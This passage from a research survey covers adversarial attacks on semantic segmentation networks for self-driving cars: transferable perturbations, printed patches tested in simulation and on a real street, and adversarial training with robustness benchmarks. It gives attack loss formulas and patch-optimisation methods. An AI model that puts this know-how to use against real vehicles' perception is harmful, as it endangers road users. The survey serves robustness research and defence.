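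The experiment by Mao and colleagues with random subsets of output pixels comes closer in one respect, because it varied only the number of attacked labels. Accuracy under attack rose with that number. But they used FGSM and plain PGD, which are weak when there are many labels to change. Repeating the test with ALMA prox or masked cross-entropy would show how much of the apparent protection came from the network and how much from the weakness of the attacks.

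## Do these attacks work without access to the network, or on a real road?

Most of the attacks described so far require the target network's gradients and the ability to edit the camera image directly. Someone attacking a stranger's car usually has neither, so they must use a transfer attack, computed on a surrogate network, and deliver it by putting an object such as a printed patch in front of the camera. Transfer attacks have improved a great deal since 2021, at least between convolutional networks, but printed patches have so far done much less damage to segmentation networks.

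### Why early perturbations did not transfer

In *Transferable Attack for Semantic Segmentation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe a typical failure, in which a PGD perturbation that ruins DeepLabV3's label map does not work against its successor, DeepLabV3+. They also found that DAG transferred well only between networks of the same design trained on different data.

In *Adversarial Examples on Segmentation Models Can be Easy to Transfer*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) looked for the causes of poor transfer. One is overfitting, in which the perturbation comes to depend on peculiarities of the surrogate. With a budget of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 7.65/255, perturbations computed on networks with a ResNet backbone transferred best after about five steps and then got worse. An attacker who can't observe the target can't tell when to stop. On FCN8s, which has an older VGG backbone,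 transfer did not get worse even after 10,000 steps. Gu and colleagues attribute the difference to ResNet's residual connections, and suspect that averaging the loss over so many pixels ties the gradient more closely to the surrogate.

The other cause is scale. Segmentation networks combine information at several sizes, and each design does so differently. Under the same perturbation, PSPNet had an mIoU of 2.17% when it processed images at full size and 64.0% at half size.

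### Three ways to improve transfer

Gu and colleagues addressed both causes with dynamic scaling. At every step, the attack resizes the image and its label map by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5 before computing the gradient. In the half-size test, this lowered PSPNet's mIoU from 64.0% to 21.85%. It also stopped the overfitting, so the attack could run for 1,000 steps, although 200 already gave good transfer.

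Park, Park and Shin (2025), in *FSPGD*, attack the features inside the surrogate instead of its output. They noticed that a segmentation network gives all the cars in an image very similar features, so an ordinary attack produces much the same perturbation on each car. Their attack maximises two terms, where cos is the cosine similarity between two feature vectors:

external = −(mean over positions i of cos(clean featureᵢ, attacked featureᵢ)),

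internal = −½ · (mean over similar pairs p, q of cos(attacked featureₚ, attacked feature_q)),

loss = (t/T) · external + (1 − t/T) · internal,

where t is the current step and T the total number. Two positions count as similar if their features in the clean image have a cosine similarity above 0.5. The attack begins by making the cars' features differ from one another, then pushes every feature away from its clean value. Neither term contains a label, so the attacker doesn't need the true label map. The external term worked on its own and the internal term did not, but the changing mixture transferred better than either. Features from the middle of the network gave the best results.

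The attack in *SegTrans* is designed to break up context, on the theory that a target network uses an object's surroundings to classify it correctly even when the object is perturbed. The attack divides the image into 16 cells, keeps one small random region in each and blacks out the rest. It repeats this five times per step and combines the gradients.

The table gives mIoU on Cityscapes. For dynamic scaling, the ordinary attack is the same iterative attack at a fixed scale, run for the number of steps that transferred best. For the other two methods, it is PGD.

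| Method and budget | Surrogate | Target | Clean | Ordinary attack | Improved attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic scaling, 7.65/255 | FCN8s, VGG-16 | PSPNet, ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 17.95% | 3.72% |
| Dynamic scaling, 7.65/255 | PSPNet, ResNet-50 | DeepLabV3, ResNet-101 | 62.8% | 25.74% | 9.00% |
| FSPGD, 8/255 | PSPNet, ResNet-50 | DeepLabV3, ResNet-101 | 67.16% | 19.35% | 3.29% |
| FSPGD, 8/255 | PSPNet, ResNet-50 | SegFormer | 60.58% | 48.92% | 41.30% |
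| FSPGD, 8/255 | SegFormer | DeepLabV3, ResNet-101 | 67.16% | 38.25% | 22.06% |
| FSPGD, 8/255 | SegFormer | Mask2Former | 68.24% | 48.43% | 39.92% |
| SegTrans, 8/255 | FCN, ResNet-50 | DeepLabV3+, ResNet-101 | 64.12% | 19.76% | 3.53% |
| SegTrans, 8/255 | PSPNet, ResNet-50 | DeepLabV3+, ResNet-101 | 64.12% | 25.59% | 9.72% |
| SegTrans, 8/255 | FCN, MobileNet | PSPNet, ResNet-50 | 60.58% | 41.92% | 11.05% |

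When a perturbation made on one convolutional network is used against another, the improved attacks do nearly as much damage as white-box attacks. Transformers resist much better. SegFormer kept about two thirds of its clean score when the perturbation was made on PSPNet, and Mask2Former, another transformer, kept more than half when it was made on SegFormer. An attacker who doesn't know the target's design therefore can't count on the attack transferring well.

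An attack that does more damage to the surrogate does not necessarily transfer better. In tests by Park and colleagues with PSPNet as the surrogate, CosPGD reduced PSPNet's mIoU to 0.07% and plain PGD reduced it to 1.83%. But on DeepLabV3 with ResNet-101, CosPGD reduced mIoU to 26.65% and PGD to 19.35%. NI-FGSM, an older attack on classifiers that adds momentum to the steps, reduced it to 17.07%, so the reweighted losses from the earlier section do little to improve transfer.

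The *SegTrans* scores above are the clean mIoU minus the paper's "attack success rate", but the caption of its main table describes those rates as the mIoU that remains, so the scores may be wrong. The 3.53% is also unusually low, since attacks using two other surrogates with the same backbone left the same target with about 10% mIoU.

The comparison between SegTrans and dynamic scaling is probably unfair to dynamic scaling, which left 14.20% where SegTrans left 3.53%. All methods used the same attack settings, and SegTrans takes ten steps by default, whereas dynamic scaling was designed for hundreds.

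SegTrans also adds more noise within the same budget. Its reported signal-to-noise ratio of 30.6 decibels on Cityscapes corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 7.5/255, compared with 3.2/255 for PGD. The extra noise may explain part of the gain, but EBAD, which attacks several surrogates together, reduced the target's score to 10.25% without adding more noise than PGD.

In all three studies, the surrogate and target networks label the same dataset with the same classes. A carmaker's network may have been trained on private images with other classes, so these results don't show how well a perturbation would transfer to it.

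Attacks transfer less strongly and less predictably to adversarially trained networks. One such PSPNet scored 73.46% on clean images and 64.41% on images attacked with dynamic scaling using an undefended PSPNet. FSPGD lowered the score of another from 76.34% to 51.86%, but in one test on a defended DeepLabV3 it was weaker than plain PGD, with the network scoring 67.02% under FSPGD and 62.27% under PGD.

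### What an image file can store

These perturbations all cover the whole image, so the attacker has to change the data between the camera and the network. Anyone with that much control over a vehicle's software could also freeze the picture or replace it with one of another street. Whole-image attacks are therefore more useful for testing a network than for showing how someone is likely to attack a vehicle.

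The number format also limits what the attacker can do. An ordinary 8-bit image stores only whole numbers. If a value is 120 and the attack adds 0.25, rounding turns 120.25 back into 120. The same happens to every change smaller than half a unit, so a perturbation with a budget of 0.25/255 disappears when the image is saved. The results at that budget in earlier sections therefore apply to networks that receive floating-point numbers directly.

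If an attack lowers a value from 120 to 119.75, software that cuts off the decimals instead of rounding stores it as 119. The change grows from a quarter of a unit to one unit, so the stored image exceeds the budget. The smallest useful budget for an 8-bit image is therefore 1/255, which allows each value to go down by one, stay the same or go up by one.

With a budget of 8/255, rounding changes a value by at most a sixteenth of that budget, and the attacker can run the network on the rounded image to check that the attack still works. A camera that stored 12 bits per value would preserve smaller changes, since 0.25/255 is about four of its steps. The attacker could avoid rounding by adding the perturbation after the vehicle's software converts the image to floating-point numbers, but that requires even deeper access.

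### From a pasted patch to a printed one

A patch can take any printable colour but covers only a small part of the scene. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) found that researchers had paid little attention to physical attacks on segmentation compared with those on object detection. Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, studied patches in three increasingly realistic settings. They computed every patch with the target network's gradients, so even their road test assumed white-box access.

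They first changed the loss to make the patch affect the rest of the scene. It ignores the pixels under the patch and separates the others into those the network still labels correctly and those it already mislabels. The patch then follows the direction

γ · (gradient from correct pixels / its length) + (1 − γ) · (gradient from wrong pixels / its length),

where γ is the share of pixels outside the patch that are still correct. Dividing by the length prevents one group from drowning out the other. Unlike SegPGD's weights, which follow the step number, γ follows the attack's actual progress. On ICNet, the new loss levelled off after about 25 passes through the training images, when ordinary cross-entropy was still improving slowly after 200.

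A camera sees a poster from different distances and in different light. Expectation over transformations (EOT) prepares the patch for this by averaging the loss over random changes to its appearance and position:

best patch = the δ that maximises the average, over images, appearances and placements, of Loss(f(image with δ), y).

For Cityscapes, the researchers added noise, scaled the patch to between 80% and 120% of its size and shifted it around the centre of the image. They optimised the patch on 250 training images and tested it on the 500 validation images.

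PSPNet was the most vulnerable. A patch made with EOT, measuring 300 × 600 pixels, or 8.6% of the image, lowered its mIoU to 1%, compared with 67% for a random patch of the same size. This fits Nakka and Salzmann's finding that pyramid pooling spreads a local change across the image. ICNet, which is designed for real-time use, still had an mIoU of 38%.

The second setting was CARLA, a driving simulator, where they put the patches on billboards at three locations. They also tried a scene-specific attack, which uses the known positions of the camera and billboard to calculate exactly how the patch will appear in each image. The next table shows how many more percentage points of mIoU each optimised patch removed than a random patch did. All patches are 150 × 300 pixels, and the CARLA figures are averages over the three locations.

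| Network | Cityscapes, no EOT | Cityscapes, EOT | CARLA, no EOT | CARLA, EOT | CARLA, scene-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 16 | 12 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| BiSeNet | 24 | 18 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 5.7 |
| DDRNet | 18 | 8 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 8.0 |

The patches made without EOT were the strongest on Cityscapes but had almost no effect in the CARLA simulator. With EOT, the average effect fell from 12.7 points on Cityscapes to 4.7 in CARLA, though DDRNet's loss was nearly as large in the simulator. The decline may be due to realism, but it may also have happened because the researchers had retrained the networks on CARLA images, or because a billboard's apparent size changes as the car moves.

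Last, Nesti and colleagues tested a patch on a real street. They drove through their city with a dashboard camera, collected 1,000 images and optimised an EOT patch for ICNet. They printed it as a 1 × 2 metre poster, about a fourteenth of the area of the 3.75 × 7.5 metre simulated billboards. The poster changed the labels in a sizeable area around it, while a random poster did not. Distant parts of the scene kept their labels, and the effect weakened with the poster's distance from the camera. The paper shows example images but gives no mIoU for this test.

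They also describe practical obstacles, including the cost of large rigid prints, changing weather and finding a quiet street corner that the network labels well. They did not try the scene-specific attack outdoors. Their doubts about the practical relevance of these attacks are reasonable for this method, but a test of one poster on one network can't rule out a stronger attack. A longer study by Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022), *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models*, again found that the damage from both digital and real-world patches often stayed close to the patch.

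Patches also transfer poorly between networks. Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, made a 200 × 200 pixel patch for each of seven networks and tested every patch on all seven. The patch for BiSeNetV2 lowered that network's mIoU from 68.4% to 29.9%, and the patch for SegFormer lowered SegFormer's from 81.2% to 44.9%. No patch changed any other network's score by more than 0.25 points. In their example images, the convolutional networks made errors near the patch, while SegFormer also mislabelled distant regions, as expected from its use of attention.

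These tests were digital, with the patch always at the centre of the image. Shekhar and colleagues transformed the street scene during training and then pasted in the patch unchanged, so they never optimised it for other sizes or angles. The results in CARLA suggest such a patch would lose most of its effect on a real billboard.

Printed patches can work well when they only have to affect the object that carries them. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports a test in which researchers filmed a pedestrian from an approaching car. The detector recognised the pedestrian with a confidence above 0.9 when they held a blank sheet of A4 paper, but missed them completely when the sheet showed the patch. *On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-based Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022) reports a similar local effect for segmentation,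 where a printed patch made the network label a real cylinder as a cube. Nesti and colleagues tried to change labels beyond the patch, which is harder. Their weak result on the road therefore leaves open whether a patch on a pedestrian's jacket could hide the pedestrian from a segmentation network.

### What wrong labels mean for the vehicle

A wrong label matters only if it changes what the vehicle does. mIoU is a poor guide to this, because spreading "building" into the sky can lower it more than erasing a pedestrian. Shekhar and colleagues point to the opposite danger, in which a false fence or pavement appears in the middle of the road and causes an emergency stop.

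A car at 50 km/h travels about 0.7 metres between images if the network processes 20 a second, so a poster's apparent size and angle change from one image to the next. A planner that combines several images could ignore an error in one of them, so the poster would have to keep causing errors as the car moves. Radar or lidar may still detect an obstacle that the camera has missed. But these sensors help only if the vehicle gives their readings priority over the label map, and a false obstacle may be enough to make it brake.

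Attacks can also cause large errors in driving systems that use other kinds of network. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system whose network estimates the distance to the car ahead. They altered the area around that car in recorded videos. When the car was within 20 metres, Auto-PGD caused an average error of 34.45 metres, compared with 0.30 metres for random noise. At 20 to 40 metres, Auto-PGD caused an average error of 8.43 metres. The close-range error is alarming because it exceeds the true distance, but the recordings could not show whether the vehicle would have crashed.

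A test on such a recording is open-loop, because the network's output does not affect the next image. In a closed-loop test, the vehicle or simulator acts on each output, so a small steering error changes everything the camera sees afterwards. *AD²* (2026) runs closed-loop tests on complete driving agents and warns that errors can build up from one step to the next. *ReasonBreak* (2026) attacked driving models that reason in words before they act. Successful attacks clearly made one model, Alpamayo1, less safe, while its successor was more robust. The effect varied by type of incident, and a deviation from an already unstable path sometimes hid one failure while causing another. The size of an open-loop error is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous an attack is.

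Physical tests have begun with simpler systems. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) uses a network that predicts steering directly from road images, and measures how attacks affect steering, computing load and response time on live hardware. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) includes emergency braking and a simulated driver's reactions, which most attack studies leave out. Its results come only from simulation, and the driver follows fixed rules that may not match how people behave in an emergency.

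## How much robustness does adversarial training give, and how is it measured?

Halmosi and colleagues note that adversarial training has remained effective for classifiers over time. It has a poorer record for segmentation networks, because several that looked robust at publication labelled almost no pixels correctly under later attacks. A robustness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which attack was used to measure it.

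### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the images as they are. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest loss on the worst version of each image that the budget allows:

minimum over θ of the average over all images of [maximum over δ of Loss(f(x + δ), y)], with |δ| ≤ ε for every colour value.

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. In the two-pixel network from the section on building attacks, for example, pixel B's road logit exceeds its car logit by 3.0 on the clean image. Its loss is therefore only 0.05, and ordinary training has little left to improve. But an attack with a budget of 8 can lower that gap by 8 × (0.40 + 0.20) = 4.8, to −1.8, which raises the loss to 1.95. To keep the label correct under this attack, training has to raise the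 clean gap above 4.8 or reduce the two derivatives until their sizes add up to less than 0.375.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so training substitutes a short attack. Gu and colleagues use this loop:

1. Take a batch of training images and split it into two halves.
2. Leave the first half clean. Attack the second half, using the network's current weights.
3. Add the loss on the clean half to the loss on the attacked half.
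4. Update the weights, then repeat with the next batch and new perturbations.

Leaving half of the training images unattacked is meant to protect accuracy on ordinary images. The attack accounts for most of the computation, because each attack step takes about as much as a training update. According to Croce and colleagues, k attack steps multiply the computation needed for training by k + 1 when every image is attacked. If only half of the images are attacked, the factor is 1 + k/2, or 2.5 for three steps and 4.5 for seven.

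Training on one-step attacks would take less compute than training on iterative ones. For classifiers, plain FGSM training causes gradient masking, so it gives robustness only against one-step attacks, though refined versions avoid this problem. Gu and colleagues argue that even the refined versions do not work well for segmentation, because a single step fools too few pixels to teach the network much.

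### Four ways to change the training

Xu, Zhao and Jia (2021), in *Dynamic Divide-and-Conquer Adversarial Training for Robust Semantic Segmentation*, trained PSPNet and DeepLabV3 on half-attacked batches, with three attack steps and a budget of about 8/255. They then tried to improve on this baseline. Their reasoning was that some clean pixels change label under attack and so probably lie near a decision boundary, where one set of output layers struggles to learn the clean and the attacked version together. Their method, DDC-AT, adds two temporary branches to the network and works as follows:

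1. Label the clean image and its attacked version, and compare the two label maps.
2. Train an auxiliary branch on the clean pixels whose label changed.
3. Train the main branch on all other clean pixels and on every attacked pixel.
4. Train a mask branch to predict which pixels should go to the auxiliary branch.

As the network becomes more resistant to the training attack, fewer pixels change label, and by the end of training nearly all pixels go to the main branch. The finished network uses only that branch, so the defence adds no computation at inference. On Cityscapes, six attack steps lowered the undefended PSPNet's mIoU from 74.6% to 2.1%, the baseline's from 69.0% to 25.8%, and DDC-AT's from 71.7% to 28.7%.

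SegPGD training, by Gu and colleagues, keeps the batches in which half the images are attacked, but replaces PGD with SegPGD, which in its early steps concentrates on pixels the network labels correctly. The stronger attack is meant to give the network better training examples without more steps or computation.

*Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* also changes the attack, using one called EroSeg that starts with pixels the network classifies correctly but with low confidence, then spreads to the others. The training objective adds the loss on each clean image to a weighted loss on the attacked version.

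Croce and colleagues instead change the weights from which training starts. A segmentation network usually takes its backbone from a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and such a classifier is not robust. Their method, PIR-AT, takes the backbone from an adversarially trained classifier and starts only the remaining layers from random weights. It then attacks every training image with PGD at a budget of 4/255. They also tried training with their own attack losses but found no improvement over cross-entropy. They had expected this of the Jensen-Shannon loss, which does little to correct pixels that the network misclassifies with high confidence.

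The next table shows how much the starting point matters on PASCAL VOC. All rows use UPerNet with ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional backbone. Training compute is calculated from the k + 1 rule and given relative to 50 epochs of ordinary training, where an epoch is one pass through the training images. The other figures are pixel accuracy.

| Backbone at the start | Attack steps | Epochs | Cost | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
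|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 3 | 93.4% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 3 | 92.9% | 86.7% | 50.2% | 9.3% |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 18 | 93.1% | 86.5% | 44.1% | 4.6% |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 6 | 91.9% | 86.7% | 65.3% | 22.0% |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 6 | 92.7% | 88.6% | 71.7% | 28.1% |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 36 | 92.8% | 88.6% | 71.5% | 23.7% |

A segmentation network that starts from an ordinary classifier gains practically no robustness from 50 epochs of adversarial training with two attack steps, although the same number of steps and epochs is enough to train a robust classifier on ImageNet. At 8/255, the segmentation network needs six times as many epochs to become about as robust as one that starts from a robust classifier. This comparison excludes the compute used to train the robust classifier, which is reasonable only because such classifiers are available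 to download.

### How short tests mislead

The evidence for half-attacked training came from attacks with few iterations, and Gu and colleagues later ran attacks with more. The table gives the mIoU of their PSPNets on Cityscapes under PGD with a budget of 8/255. The DDC-AT network is the one its inventors released.

| Training | Clean | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
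| Ordinary | 73.98% | 0.96% | 0.61% | 0.42% | 0.27% |
| DDC-AT | 71.86% | 24.40% | 20.90% | 17.93% | 12.97% |
| PGD, 3 steps | 71.28% | 28.79% | 17.3% | 9.29% | 3.95% |
| SegPGD, 3 steps | 71.01% | 33.52% | 25.23% | 19.22% | 13.04% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 69.85% | 26.00% | 24.75% | 23.86% | 22.8% |
| SegPGD, 7 steps | 70.21% | 27.13% | 25.56% | 24.29% | 23.13% |

Under a ten-step attack, both networks trained with three attack steps appear more robust than both networks trained with seven. Under a 100-step attack, the order is reversed and the PSPNet trained with three-step PGD loses most of its apparent robustness, so ten steps are too few to rank these networks correctly.

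The table also shows that the number of attack steps used in training matters more than the loss. Under a 100-step evaluation attack, training with SegPGD instead of PGD gains 9 points when the training attack has three steps, but only 0.3 when it has seven. A better loss seems mainly to compensate for a training attack that is too short.

Xu, Zhao and Jia report that, on PASCAL VOC, raising the number of attack steps from 6 to 10 or 20 changed the mean mIoU by no more than 2.5%, and they took the six-step results as roughly the worst case. Gu and colleagues found a larger drop with the same kind of network, a DDC-AT PSPNet, which scored 28.46% after 10 steps, 19.03% after 20 and 10.51% after 100. Both teams used the same budget and step size, but Gu and colleagues started from a random point inside the budget, while Xu, Zhao and Jia started from the clean image.

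The attack's starting point may matter here because the original results contain a sign of gradient masking. On PASCAL VOC, two white-box steps lowered the DDC-AT PSPNet's mIoU only from 76.0% to 75.6%, while two-step perturbations transferred from an adversarially trained DeepLabV3 lowered it to 61.5%. An attacker with the network's own gradients should do at least as well as one without them, so those gradients were probably of little use near the clean image. The effect had disappeared by six steps, when the white-box attack lowered mIoU to 33.8% and the transfer attack to 46.1%. On Cityscapes, the two kinds of attack did about equal damage after two steps.

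EroSeg training has so far faced only short tests. The next table gives mIoU on Cityscapes for networks trained with seven attack steps.

| Training attack | PSPNet, clean | PSPNet, 20 steps | DeepLabV3, clean | DeepLabV3, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.23% | 2.75% | 60.09% | 1.54% |
| PGD | 49.58% | 20.70% | 46.69% | 21.92% |
| SegPGD | 44.25% | 15.98% | 45.04% | 20.01% |
| CosPGD | 45.16% | 20.81% | 46.29% | 23.42% |
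| EroSeg | 51.58% | 21.39% | 50.94% | 25.41% |

EroSeg scores best in every column among the defended networks, but under attack it leads plain PGD training by only 0.7 points for PSPNet and 3.5 for DeepLabV3. The results also contradict Gu and colleagues' findings on SegPGD. Across both networks, both datasets and both training lengths, SegPGD training did worse than PGD training in seven of eight cases after 20 steps.

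Twenty attack steps are too few to settle either question, since the PSPNet that Gu and colleagues trained with three-step PGD fell from 17.3% after 20 steps to 3.95% after 100. The step size may also be too small. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* sets α, the usual symbol for the step size, to 0.001. If that refers to colours on a scale from 0 to 1, three training steps move a value by at most 0.77/255, less than a tenth of the budget. If the tests used the same α, twenty steps could move a value by at most 5.1/255. This would help explain why the undefended PSPNet still scored 6.12% after ten steps, while Gu and colleagues measured 0.96% on theirs.

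### Why DDC-AT's robustness disappeared

A 100-step attack at 8/255 left DDC-AT with an mIoU of 12.97% on Cityscapes. Matyasko and colleagues attacked a PSPNet trained with DDC-AT at only 1/255 and reduced its mIoU to 2.1% with TsallisPGD, 1.6% with masked cross-entropy and 1.5% with CosPGD. Every perturbation within 1/255 is also within 8/255, so for the same network and test procedure, the worst-case mIoU at 8/255 cannot be higher than at 1/255. Unless the test procedure explains the whole difference, the earlier attack left the mIoU well above the worst case.

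The choice of loss explains only a small part of the gap. With ordinary cross-entropy, the newer attack still lowered mIoU to 6.4% at 1/255. It ran for 300 steps with an adaptive step size and a shrinking budget, while the older attack ran for 100 steps with both fixed.

The test procedures also differ. Matyasko and colleagues evaluated the central crop of each image. According to Halmosi and colleagues, both older studies cut each image into overlapping tiles and used mirrored copies of the clean images. These additions raise the clean score, which was 71.86% for Gu and colleagues but 64.7% for Matyasko and colleagues. Overlapping tiles give some pixels several predictions, which might also weaken a perturbation's effect, though nobody measured this separately.

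DDC-AT provides some robustness, but only at perturbation budgets far below the one it was trained for. The table shows the lowest pixel accuracy that any of Matyasko and colleagues' six attacks reached on Cityscapes.

| PSPNet | Clean | 0.25/255 | 0.5/255 | 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.3% | 6.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| DDC-AT | 94.9% | 62.9% | 26.2% | 2.7% |

Adversarial training gives clear protection against changes of a quarter of a colour level, but almost none against changes of one full level, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store. On PASCAL VOC, Croce and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a network trained with DDC-AT to 0.2% using changes of up to two levels (2/255).

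### Combining attacks image by image

No single attack finds the worst case for every image. Croce and colleagues therefore built the Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA), which attacks each image three times, using the masked, balanced masked and Jensen-Shannon losses in turn. Each run takes 300 steps and uses the shrinking budget. For the same total number of steps, the shrinking budget nearly always did more damage than either one long run at a fixed budget or three restarts of 100 steps.

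For pixel accuracy, the suite keeps the most damaging result for each image. Suppose three attacks leave 40%, 25% and 60% of the pixels correct in one image and 30%, 50% and 20% in another. The best single attack is the first, which leaves an average of 35% correct. Keeping the lowest result for each image, 25% and 20%, gives an average of 22.5%. This is fair because an attacker with white-box access can also run several attacks and keep the best.

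The same method does not work directly for mIoU, because the score pools the pixel counts of all test images. Whether a different attack on one image helps therefore depends on the choices for all the others. Trying every combination would take far too long. SEA uses an approximate search instead:

1. Start with the results of the single attack that gives the lowest mIoU over the whole test set.
2. Put the images in random order. For each one, check whether another attack's result would lower the total mIoU, and switch if so.
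3. Repeat with a new order until a full round brings no improvement.

This usually takes five to ten rounds and very little compute, because the program only has to recombine stored pixel counts. The program may miss the best combination, so the true worst case can be somewhat lower than the reported mIoU.

Combining the attacks matters most for mIoU. On the PIR-AT UPerNet for PASCAL VOC at 8/255, the strongest single attack for each metric left 73.9% accuracy and 38.4% mIoU, while the combination left 71.7% and 34.6%. Longer runs of 500 steps did not improve the attacks enough to justify the extra computation.

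SEA lacks an attack that works without gradients, which AutoAttack, the corresponding suite for classifiers, includes and which can expose gradient masking. SEA may therefore overestimate the robustness of a defence that works by masking. Croce and colleagues acknowledge this gap but consider such overestimation unlikely for adversarially trained networks. The transfer results for DDC-AT suggest that weak adversarial training can mask gradients near the clean image, although SEA still broke DDC-AT.

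Halmosi and colleagues, whose ten-attack test includes SEA, describe it as a set of four losses instead of three, probably because they used a different version. Their own two attacks replace the usual PGD step with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each colour value. One of these maximises plain cross-entropy, and it was the most damaging of the ten on 66.6% of the Cityscapes images for one adversarially trained PSPNet. This can be reconciled with the poor results for cross-entropy elsewhere, because maximising cross-entropy keeps raising the loss on pixels that are already misclassified, and a network that keeps most of its labels has fewer of those. The results of Matyasko and colleagues fit this explanation. On the PIR-AT UPerNet, cross-entropy left only 0.3 points more accuracy than TsallisPGD at 4/255, but 22.4 points more at 12/255.

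### What PIR-AT retains

PIR-AT has been much more robust than DDC-AT to new attacks. The next table gives the results for UPerNet with ConvNeXt-T on PASCAL VOC.

| Attack and measure | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TsallisPGD, pixel accuracy | 92.7% | 88.7% | 72.8% | 30.7% |
| SEA, pixel accuracy | 92.7% | 88.6% | 71.7% | 28.1% |
| TsallisPGD, mIoU | 75.2% | 64.7% | 39.0% | 9.7% |
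| SEA, mIoU | 75.2% | 64.9% | 34.6% | 5.5% |

With their ten attacks, Halmosi and colleagues measured 71.84% accuracy and 32.79% mIoU at a budget of 8/255. Three teams using different attacks therefore measured accuracies within about one point of each other. This agreement, which was missing for DDC-AT, does not prove that 71% is the worst case. The single TsallisPGD run did less damage than the older SEA suite at the two larger budgets, though it used a third as many steps.

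The network remains robust beyond its training budget of 4/255, but not at 12/255. Its accuracy at 8/255 is less impressive than it sounds, because background makes up 74% of the pixels in the PASCAL VOC validation set, and a network that labelled every pixel as background would score about as well. That network's mIoU would be below 4%, however, and PIR-AT's is higher, so PIR-AT does preserve objects. On object pixels alone, Halmosi and colleagues measured an accuracy of 86.39% before the attack and 52.99% after.

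Robustness also depends on the architecture. Croce and colleagues used PIR-AT on a PSPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone as well, and it kept an mIoU of only 11.2% at 8/255. Gu and colleagues report 17.0% for a network of the same design trained with seven-step PGD, but they used a hundred-step attack that is weaker than SEA.

None of these images are road scenes. On ADE20K, the method's other dataset, the accuracy of a UPerNet trained with PIR-AT fell from 70.5% to 26.4% at 8/255. This result is weaker than the one on PASCAL VOC, which has fewer classes, so the PASCAL VOC figures may not carry over to Cityscapes.

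### The price on road scenes

Halmosi and colleagues ran the strongest Cityscapes test among these studies, using ten attacks. They tested released networks and networks they trained themselves, including some trained on batches in which every image was attacked. The table shows the results for PSPNet at a budget of 8/255.

| Training | Images attacked | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Clean mIoU | Attacked mIoU |
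|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 93.09% | 0.00% | 66.28% | 0.00% |
| DDC-AT | Half | 92.80% | 0.01% | 63.90% | 0.01% |
| PGD | Half | 92.52% | 0.03% | 61.85% | 0.04% |
| SegPGD | Half | 91.77% | 0.01% | 59.71% | 0.01% |
| PGD | All | 83.83% | 51.45% | 32.74% | 16.37% |
| SegPGD | All | 83.32% | 69.84% | 31.19% | 20.29% |

Every network trained on batches in which half the images were attacked fails completely. Halmosi and colleagues had suspected this because these networks lost so little accuracy on clean images, whereas classifiers are known to lose accuracy as they gain robustness. Plausibly, training on the clean half of each batch preserves features that are accurate but fragile, and the short attack on the other half is too weak to remove them.

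This result covers three-step PGD and SegPGD training. Gu and colleagues did not release their networks. The scores of those they trained with seven steps hardly declined between 10 and 100 attack steps. Stronger attacks could still lower their score of 23.13%, but the table does not show that it would fall to zero.

Attacking every training image makes the network more robust, but it cuts clean mIoU by about half, to 31.19% for SegPGD training. That is well below the 53.4% that Arnab and colleagues measured for ENet, the smallest network in their comparison, on images of the same size. A vehicle would have this lower accuracy on every journey, whether or not anyone attacked it. Under attack, the adversarially trained network keeps an mIoU of 20.29%, about twice the score of a fixed prediction that ignores the image.

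Here, networks trained with SegPGD scored 18 points higher in accuracy and 4 points higher in mIoU under attack than those trained with PGD. This result and the gains found by Gu and colleagues support using a stronger attack in training. However, Croce and colleagues saw no such benefit from their losses, and SegPGD mostly did worse than PGD in the EroSeg experiments. The studies differ in the share of attacked images, the number of steps and the backbone, so we can't tell from them when the choice of loss matters.

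The loss of clean accuracy may also be avoidable. On PASCAL VOC, a PSPNet trained by Halmosi and colleagues only on attacked images had a clean mIoU of 24.31%, while one that Croce and colleagues trained with PIR-AT, also only on attacked images, had 68.9%. PIR-AT used a robust backbone, five attack steps instead of three and half the training budget, and any of these could explain part of the difference. With ConvNeXt-T, PIR-AT reduced clean accuracy by less than one point. A better trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness is therefore plausible on Cityscapes, but these studies include no PIR-AT network trained on road scenes.

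### Small objects disappear first

The usual mIoU can hide the loss of small objects, just as pixel accuracy can. Halmosi and colleagues compare two ways of averaging IoU:

pooled mIoU = mean over classes of [sum over images of TP / sum over images of (TP + FP + FN)],

image-wise mIoU = mean over images and classes of [TP / (TP + FP + FN)].

Suppose one image contains a bird of 10,000 pixels and another a bird of 100 pixels. If an attack erases the small bird and leaves the large one intact, the pooled IoU for birds is 10,000/10,100, or 99%. The image-wise IoU is the average of 100% and 0%, or 50%.

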